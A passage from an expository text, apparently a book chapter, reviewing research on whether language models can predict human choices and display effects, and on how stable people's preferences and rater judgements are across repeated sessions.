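|---|---|
| New choices by known people | The model has an employee's answers to other questions and predicts whether she will join the plan |
| New people | It predicts the choices of later recruits, who get the same plan and the same form |
| New problems | It predicts choices about a plan with a smaller contribution from the firm |
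| New displays | It predicts choices about the old plan on a form that enrols people automatically |

The tests usually get harder from top to bottom. A model can predict new people's choices well by predicting whatever most people chose before. But if the firm has always asked employees to sign up themselves, nobody in its records has chosen under automatic enrolment, and the model has to learn the effect of the default from some other source.

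### Scoring the difference

Suppose that 55% of people choose an option under the old display and 65% choose it under the new one. A model predicts 60% both times. It is within five points each time, which looks respectable, yet it implies that the display makes no difference. The errors add up because they have opposite signs:

error in the effect = error under the new display − error under the old one = (−5) − (+5) = −10 points

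Another model predicts 70% and 80%. Its errors are three times as large, but it predicts the ten-point effect exactly, so it is the better model for deciding whether to change the display.

Display effects are even harder to detect in scores for individual predictions. If half the people see each of two displays, an effect of d = 0.2 accounts for about 1% of the variation in their answers, so a model that ignores the display can score almost as well as one that predicts its effect perfectly.

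Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in real data. They had three small language models answer on behalf of 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate change. Each person had either done one of 11 exercises, such as writing a letter to future generations, or been in a control group. The exercises change more than the display because they add information and arguments, but researchers score the predictions in the same way. Li and Ji compared the language models with two simple regressions fitted to people's real answers.

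| Average error on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answer | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| The effect of an exercise | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions, but their errors in estimating the effects were twice as large. The comparison somewhat favors the regressions because they had been trained on the participants' answers.

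Li and Ji also chose between prompts by checking which one best predicted answers in the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that did best showed the model six real answers from similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In one combination, where the outcome was how much work people did to have trees planted, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model first reason about the person's values improved the estimates in eight of the nine combinations, but its control-group results were mixed and would not have led a researcher to choose it.

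The models seem to have overstated how much people act on their beliefs. Participants' belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with the tree-planting work, but in one model's simulated data the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. Larger or newer models might do better. Li and Ji examined three experiments, all about climate.

### Models trained on psychology experiments

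In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published the neural network that Ho and Griffiths describe, which predicted people's choices between gambles better than the psychological theories did. It could also predict choices between pairs of gambles it had not seen. However, its inputs were only the payoffs and probabilities, so it makes the same prediction however somebody words the gambles. Such a network could not reproduce the effect of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

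A language model can take a display's wording as input. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices, as plain text that included the instructions, what each participant saw and every choice. They then trained an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur.

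The table converts their scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made. The specialised models are psychologists' models of each task.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | None available |

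The change of cover story comes closest to a new display. In the original task, participants pick a spaceship to take them to a planet, where they look for treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets, which appear nowhere in Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted choices in the carpet version better than a specialised model fitted to the spaceship version.

This is a success, but the score measures how well Centaur predicts choices under the new story, not how much the story changed them. Centaur is also given each person's earlier choices in the session. A model that made no use of the story could still do well by using those choices to predict, for example, that a participant who tends to repeat rewarded choices will do so again.

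Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relies on the instructions. For the four tasks on which it had done best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it outperformed those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur depends on superficial statistical patterns and does not really understand the instructions.

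The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcripts still contained the choices of people who had never been told to press J and did not always do so, so a good predictor should soon learn to disregard the instruction. The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss. Centaur predicted better with the full text than with any altered version, so it uses the description to some extent. But its high scores on ordinary tests may depend a good deal on people's habits during a session, and there is no record of those habits for a display that does not exist yet.

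Centaur can also run without a history, by feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In one task of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs, Binz and colleagues found that it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less success in other tasks. In one where the better option switches from time to time, it describes a stark gap between Centaur's predictions and its simulated behaviour. In a card-sorting test that was not in the training data, a specialised model was better at both predicting and simulating behaviour, and Centaur stuck to outdated rules far more than people do.

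Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters more in practice for new displays, because a theory of why people accept defaults can help predict what a new default will do, whereas a model fitted to past behaviour needs similar cases in its data. A forecaster might not mind the lack of a theory if the forecasts are right.

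### Copies of individual respondents

Other researchers use language models to imitate particular people. They give a model what someone has said about herself and ask it to answer new questions as she would. Such a model is often called a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, completed surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld these answers from the model and dropped questions from the test if they overlapped with the interview or with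 other survey questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |

The same people gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the best copies are close to the highest accuracy anyone could expect. Knowing a person's age, race, politics and other demographics barely improved on guessing the most common answer. Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, about the same as Claude with both the interview and the survey. Unlike Claude, the trees needed other people's answers to the target question.

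A long interview helped to predict what people would say about politics or religion, but not how they would divide money in the games. Copies given only demographics made choices that differed from people's by an average of 0.27, and copies given the interview and survey differed by 0.29. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21. The copies were also more self-interested and calculating than the people.

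*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a similar accuracy of about 72% for twins built from Twin-2K-500, a set of four surveys of 2,058 Americans. The meaning of such a figure depends on the scoring method. If nearly everyone rates chocolate above liver, a twin that always gives the national average will correlate strongly with any person's ratings across foods, but its answers won't show who likes liver more than other people do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instead compares people with one another on each question. Detailed personal information helped the twins predict these differences, but the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was modest, about as strong as that between height and intelligence.

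*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in copies that predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires. Many had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to typical answers, and only a few combinations of model and trait gave clear evidence of capturing the individual.

The results above mostly concern new choices by known people. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the twins could also predict what new people would do with new products in a pricing task, but the evidence does not extend to other kinds of question. This seriously limits their use for predicting choices from prices, since people can choose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

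### Simulated experiments

A researcher can also use language models to simulate an experiment, giving one group of simulated people the old text and another group the new text. The difference between the groups is the predicted effect of the change.

In the largest test described in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), predictions by GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in American survey experiments. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in training, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. It did much worse on field experiments. The correlation would be 1 even if every predicted effect were twice the real one, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right.

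The predicted effects are often the wrong size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) simulated an experiment on how accurate people think information is. Their models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes varied from model to model. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the right direction in three foreign-policy experiments, and they recommend such simulations for deciding which treatments are worth testing on people. Park and colleagues found that their copies exaggerated the effects in the five experiments. Interviews and surveys removed about 46% of the exaggeration (confidence interval 27% to 73%).

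Training a model on experiments may help it predict choices under new displays. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trains a model on three quarters of the conditions in a large set of studies and tests it on the rest, which is close to a test of new displays. The model generalized better to new conditions than to new questions, perhaps because it had learned the effects of the conditions but could not predict the baseline answers to an unfamiliar question. But the score measures the distance between predicted and real answers in each condition, so a model that predicts 60% in two conditions would still score well if the real answers were both close to 60%, even though it misses any difference between them.

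The most direct recent test scores models on the effects themselves. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present Chiron, an open model that they trained on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 published experiments. Journals rarely publish each participant's answers, so the researchers created artificial respondents whose averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published figures. They then had Chiron simulate 15 other experiments and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the model they had built it from.

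| | Chiron | Original model | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in effect size (25 effects, in d) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.25–3.90 |

Chiron also got the direction right for 38 of 42 effects, compared with 33 to 35 for the others.

An average error of 1.25 or more is surprisingly large for such capable models. Much of it probably arises because d is the change in the average answer divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a new text raises the average answer by 5 points, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. Then d is 0.2. If the simulated people give nearly identical answers, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the same 5 points give a d of 2. Ye and colleagues found that the simulated people's answers were too alike in the three larger models, and in one study all three models gave answers with no variation. They suspect that training chatbots to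 be helpful pushes them towards the most typical answer.

Chiron's more varied respondents led to fewer false alarms. Chiron correctly showed no significant effect in 14 comparisons, while the other models did so in 2 to 5. But it detected only 20 of the effects that people showed, compared with 29 to 31 for the others.

These results are a clear advance, but an error of 0.22 is still large compared with most display effects. The preregistered nudge studies mentioned earlier had an average effect of 0.23, so a forecast for a typical nudge could be wrong by the whole effect. Some of the error must come from chance in the human experiments. Many of the experiments also change more than the display, because they give people a different situation to imagine.

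Chiron's advantage shrinks as the tests get harder. It correctly predicted 52% of new people's answers in areas covered by its training on individual choices, nearly ten points ahead of its best rival. In four areas left out of that training, it correctly predicted 39%, two points ahead.

### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

Economists want such predictions to help estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life or less stressful work, which neither wages nor ordinary surveys measure reliably. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to make the same choices that a sample of Americans faced.

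People read pairs of life stories, each told from birth to death in three to five paragraphs, and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" One story follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers wrote 28 such stories and randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of birth. They also added or left out a sentence about hardship at work and another about good health. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble American adults. GPT-5.4 was given the same pairs and told to answer as an adult American, either immediately or after reasoning. It made its choices before the human results were public, so it could not have copied them.

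Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by predicting the majority choice. If 70% of people choose life A, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks A agrees with 70% of people.

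Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to allow for this. People often changed their answer when they saw a pair again four weeks later, and the researchers used these changes to separate random answers from real differences in taste. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the life that most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with reasoning (standard errors of about 12 points). Giving it each respondent's age, family and attitudes did not noticeably improve the results, so it seems able to predict roughly what a typical American would like but not how individual tastes differ.

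They also calculated how much income each feature of a life is worth. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it predicted choices better but overvalued the two features by 126% and 75%.

Abdel Haq and colleagues claim that a language model contains information about human preferences that nobody has measured, because people reveal what they value when they write novels, obituaries and posts about their careers. They suggest using models to pilot surveys, to make estimates from human answers more precise, and to study people who left writing behind but whom nobody can survey. They present these uses as a complement to human data, and say that the credibility of the results depends on checking them against real answers. Nobody could run those checks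 for people who can no longer answer.

The experiment also contains a true display effect, because the order of the two stories varied. The table compares how strongly each model's choices depended on order, with the effect on people set to 1.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 0.33 | −5.15 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | 1.68 |
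| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| o3 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | −4.47 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answering immediately predict people's choices equally well. But GPT-4.1 shows less than half of the human order effect, while GPT-5.4 shows an effect five times as strong in the opposite direction. Someone who used GPT-5.4's immediate answers to predict how choices would change if the stories swapped places would get the direction wrong.

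This does little harm to the study's purpose, since the researchers wanted to know what people value in a life and treated order as a nuisance to correct for. But it shows that a model can be informative about the options even if it is useless for predicting how the display affects choices.

### When a value and a style always coincide

A model may also predict recorded choices well because it has learned the display instead of the value. This is hard to detect in ordinary data. If the answers that raters prefer are usually both more careful and more formal, a model that has learned only to favor formality will predict most of their choices.

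Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test that separates the two. They invented users who choose between AI tools. One user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that acts fairly and writes informally. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model being tested has to predict a new one, in which the styles have changed places:

| | Option the user always chose | Option the user always rejected |
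|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal | Acts fairly, informal |
| Test, with styles swapped | Avoids harm, informal | Acts fairly, formal |

A model that has learned the value predicts the harmless, informal tool, while one that has learned the style predicts the formal tool. Both explanations fit the examples perfectly, so only the new choice can show which one the model has learned. The model has to predict a choice in which options and displays are no longer paired as they were in the examples.

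Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all of them scored below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and giving the models 40 examples worked no better than giving them five. Asking them to reason first lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they then focused on the surface features. When they were told to follow the deeper value, the average was still only 33%. Results varied by value, from 51% for tradition to well below the average for others.

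The users are imaginary, so there are no real choices against which to count the 30% as errors. The users' choices would make just as much sense if they cared most about style, so treating the value as the right answer is a normative assumption. That assumption is reasonable for harm and formality, but less so for some other pairs. In one pair, the "shallow" feature is whether a tool adapts to its user, which changes what the tool does as well as how it looks.

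To check their materials, Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value a user held, and the participants predicted the intended option in 91% of cases. This was much easier than the models' task, which was to work out the value from examples. Language models also did well when told the value. It is therefore uncertain how many people would pass the full test.

The benchmark is also limited to models from 2024 and 2025, and it puts examples in a prompt, which is not the same as training a reward model on thousands of comparisons. In real data, a value and a style are also rarely linked perfectly. Even so, the result suggests that collecting more of the same data would not help. Forty examples in which formality and harmlessness always go together contain no more information about which one matters than five do. Developers would need comparisons that separate them, such as the same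 answer in two styles.

### The predictor's own display

The prompt given to a language model is also a display. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested several versions of their prompt on an older model, GPT-4o, with 2,500 pairs of stories. Labelling the stories A and B or I and II caused little overall bias towards either position. The labels 1 and 2 favoured the first story, and X and Y caused the largest distortion. Reversing the order changed the model's stated probability of choosing a story by about 11 points when it was fairly sure of its choice and by about 28 when it was nearly undecided. Repeating the same prompt changed it by only about 3.5.

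The permitted answers also matter. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorse in general with the ones they follow in specific dilemmas. The study concerns the models' own preferences, not their predictions about people, but it shows how much a result can depend on the form of the question.

When the models had to pick one of two values or actions, the correlation between their rankings from the general questions and from the dilemmas varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it was about 0.2, and it rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they rarely picked either action. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings,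 so the improvement came from dropping comparisons on which a model had no firm preference. Forced choices had hidden that indecision, as they would in a simulated survey that accepts only A or B.

When a researcher simulates a change of display by editing the prompt, a change in the model's answer may predict how people would react, or it may only be an effect of the new prompt on the model. Averaging over both orders of the options removes the model's order bias, but it also removes any human order effect the researcher hoped to predict. The researcher could instead describe the display in words, for example by stating that participants saw option A at the top of the page, and vary the order in the prompt separately. Only the change in the answer that comes from changing the description would count as a prediction about people, and it would still need checking against people who had seen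 both displays.

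## Whether the same people choose the same way later

Researchers test a predictive model against answers that people have already given, but the same people may answer differently later. In the test of AI copies of 1,052 Americans, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, a figure called their test-retest agreement. The highest accuracy any model could reach depends on why people changed their answers, so it is not necessarily 79.5%.

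Suppose a rater chooses answer A over answer B on Monday, then B over A on Thursday. She may have misread something, changed her mind, or had no preference and picked an answer because the screen required one. A developer would want to discount a choice based on a misreading and might want to follow a change of mind. If she never had a preference, neither choice is evidence of what she values.

### Two explanations of 80% agreement

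Suppose that people choose between two options, and 80% of their choices are the same when they choose again. One explanation is that everybody has a stable preference but slips with probability e. Two choices match if the person slips neither time or both times:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

This gives a slip rate of about 11%. A model that knew everybody's preference would match 89% of the recorded choices.

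The other explanation is that people have firm preferences on 60% of the questions and choose between the two options at random on the other 40%. Half of the random choices would be the same both times, so agreement is again 60% + 20% = 80%. A perfect model would predict all of the firm preferences and half of the random choices, or 80% of all choices.

A model that is right 80% of the time could therefore improve by nine percentage points if people answer inconsistently because they slip, but not at all if they do so because they pick at random. Many survey questions have more than two answers, so these figures don't apply directly to the AI copies. But the copies' best score of 75.2% may be further below the ceiling than a comparison with 79.5% suggests.

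Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by asking people the same question many times. Asking once more is not enough, because under either explanation 70% of people would give the same answer three times. The table shows how often people would give their most common answer if asked ten times.

| Times a person gives her most common answer | Everyone slips 11% of the time | 60% firm preferences, 40% coin tosses |
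|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30% | 60% |
| Seven to nine | 68% | 14% |
| Five or six | 2% | 26% |

Slips and coin tosses should be as common after ten minutes as after ten weeks, but more people really change their minds as time passes, so agreement between earlier and later choices should fall. Someone who has changed her mind should also stick to the new answer for a while instead of going back and forth.

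### Political opinions and attitudes to risk

Researchers interviewed the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960 for an American election survey. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions in different interviews. He concluded that many voters had no opinion on these issues and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

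People may have had real opinions that vague questions measured badly, and some may have changed their minds over the two years, so low correlations do not prove Converse's view that many people had no real opinion. Surveys that offer "I don't know" as an answer provide better evidence for it. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding that option changes the results dramatically, which suggests that some people had been answering only because they felt they were expected to.

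Correlation also differs from agreement. If 95% of people choose option A on each of two occasions, and chance alone determines who makes up the other 5% each time, about 90% of people will repeat their choice. The correlation between the two occasions will still be zero, because a person's first choice does not help predict their second.

Far more data exist on people's willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of this willingness from 33 long-running surveys, which had 579,114 respondents in total. Its statistical model uses the time between measurements to separate random error from real change. A weak correlation between measurements taken close together is counted as error, and a fall in the correlation as the interval grows is counted as change. Reliability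 is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| What people say about themselves | How willing they are to take risks | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) |
| What people say they do | How many drinks they had last week | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) |
| What people choose in a task | How often they pick the riskier lottery | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) |

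This result is a problem for anyone who trusts choices more than statements. About three quarters of the differences between people in a typical task seem to be random error, so a single laboratory session is a poor way to tell who likes risk. The result does not extend to all behaviour. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. Smoking is a daily habit, whereas a laboratory lottery is an unfamiliar choice with little at stake.

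Stable answers may also be wrong. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous can say so every year without ever doing anything risky. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the measures agreed poorly with one another, which raises doubts about whether they measure the same preference. There is also less evidence on tasks. They account for only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations between repeated measurements, and those mostly cover shorter intervals.

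### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a task closer to the comparisons that train AI systems than political questions or lotteries are. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly relatives depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger of the two studies.

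The larger study covers 52 people. On three easy pairs of patients, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, where participants disagreed with one another, the rates were 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

These percentages are higher than test-retest agreement because they measure how often a person's choices match that person's most common one. On the first hard pair, two random choices by the same person would match a little under 80% of the time, almost the same as in the example above. A model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right about 86% of the time, between the ceilings of 80% and 89%.

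The individual results show why. The paper lists 55 people for this pair, three more than in the rest of its analysis. Twenty (36%) always made the same choice, 26 made their usual choice between 70% and 99% of the time, and nine did so less than 70% of the time. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of departing from their usual choice at each showing, only about 5% would have been perfectly consistent over 20 showings, and about 22% over ten. If everyone had either a firm preference or none, far fewer people would be in the middle group. The participants probably included some with firm preferences, some who chose almost at random and many who leaned one way without being sure.

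Carelessness explains little of this. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They were also slower when they departed from their usual choice, taking a median of eight seconds instead of six. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how highly each person rated the two patients from all of that person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. People changed their choice more often when the two ratings were close (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in ratings and consistency). People who are indifferent between two patients can pick either one without having changed their minds.

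The display may also have caused some of the changes. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' characteristics, so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs. Someone who gives more weight to whatever comes first would then change her answer even if she judged the patients the same way every day. To separate the effect of the display from that of time, researchers would have to keep the display the same for some repeats.

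Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared what the models predicted for millions of possible pairs. Models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of different people on 73.4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were therefore noisier. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. That is a better benchmark for the 79.6%, and the nine-point gap is evidence that the real participants were less consistent than the simulated ones.

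### Changed minds and tired minds

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

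Unstable answers are, almost by definition, harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how often they changed their answers to repeated pairs and by how much the models fitted to their separate sessions differed. They then trained a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network on each person's own answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

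When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the unstable group rose significantly in three of four tests. If people made mistakes or chose at random at a constant rate, the error rate would stay level. The rise suggests that these people's judgements changed, or that they answered more and more carelessly.

Even the more stable participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should follow their later choices. They may equally have grown tired and taken a short cut, which would make the earlier choices better evidence. Because the choices fit both explanations, Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

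*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people gave reasons for such choices. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count when the interviewer asked them why. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. These look like real changes rather than slips, because the participants had noticed a consideration they had missed. But reasons are not conclusive either, since people in the choice blindness experiment readily justified answers they had rejected. The interviewer's questions may also have prompted changes that would not have happened otherwise.

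### Raters who score the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful prompts are. They used a computer measure of similarity to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

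Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71 pairs, the person had scored two different answers, and one may have been better. An appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity setting, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the reason for the large difference between the two figures is unclear.

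The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts equivalent in three of these pairs and judged one prompt worse in the other four, for instance because it concerned younger children. According to the counts in their appendix, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The 35.7% therefore includes many ratings that the researchers considered correct.

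The three equivalent pairs are a better test of wording. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in the 16.7% mentioned earlier. Most of these large differences came from two of the pairs:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
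| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The wording of the reactor prompts moved the average by 15 points, so at least part of its effect was systematic. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, which may have sounded more reckless than suppressing an automatic shutdown. For the app, the averages were almost equal, so individual changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Almost everyone considered the questions about Goldman Sachs harmless, which left little room for disagreement. The researchers also tried two reworded pairs on 15 new people and found a significant shift in one pair, but the sample was too small for this to add much.

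The clearest cases of inconsistency are 44 pairs from PRISM in which the same person twice scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores were 15 to 90 points apart, averaging 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and judged what probably caused the difference.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about geocaching scored 89 and 15 |
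| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because their scores were at least 15 points apart, which excludes every identical pair that people scored alike. The researchers also relied heavily on their own judgement to explain the swings. They attributed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to a lack of preference, because they could not think of any preference someone might have about such exchanges. That is plausible for a "Hello", but a careless click would explain the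 scores equally well.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency goes together with more permissive judgements, so it is not neutral noise.

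However, the measure of inconsistency behind this finding does not use repeated ratings. It compares how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across prompts picked at random from everything she rated:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

Suppose one rater gives every prompt about violence 100 and every harmless prompt 0. Her scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is zero. Another rater gives violent prompts anything from 40 to 80, depending on how much detail they request. Her ratio is higher, even though she might give exactly the same scores a week later. A high ratio may therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than inconsistency.

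The scale's upper limit could produce the same link. A strict rater who considers most of the violent prompts extremely harmful has to score them near 100, however much they differ in harm. This lowers the variance within the theme and raises her average score. Dividing by her own variance outside the theme corrects for raters who use only a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for scores that bunch together only on the most harmful themes.

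Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters to see how inconsistency affects verdicts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. Verdicts evidently depend on who is on the panel, but this does not establish that the more consistent panel is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

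Their practical advice is easier to accept. They suggest that developers repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to detect someone who answers at random most of the time but not to rank the other raters. With 20 repeats, the 95% interval around an agreement rate of 80% is roughly 62% to 98%.

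### Strong and slight preferences after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest without these selection problems. The study's 87 participants each compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant, and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The table adds approximate 95% intervals calculated from the reported counts.

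| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61–87% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–79% |

Even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time within three days. The difference between strong and slight preferences fits the kidney studies, in which people changed their minds more often about close calls. But with so few comparisons, it could be due to chance. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people. Participants could answer "about the same", and a change from a slight preference to a tie counted as disagreement. Someone who answered at random would therefore match their earlier answer less than half the time, so the 58.6% may reflect some real preference.

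The retest helps to interpret the accuracy of the reward model in the same work. The model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, but the researchers tested it only on strong preferences, which had proved more consistent. If people with strong preferences sometimes toss a coin but otherwise never slip, the ceiling is 74%, and the model has almost reached it. If they all have stable preferences and sometimes slip, the ceiling is

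(1 + √(2 × 0.739 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 85%

and the model could still improve by 12 points. A developer deciding whether to keep working on the model would need to know which explanation is right, and two judgements per pair can't settle it.

### Preferences that the system changes

A system that measures people's preferences can also change them. In the experiment with X's feed, people who switched to the algorithmic ranking began to follow different accounts, and X then used their later behavior to adjust the ranking.

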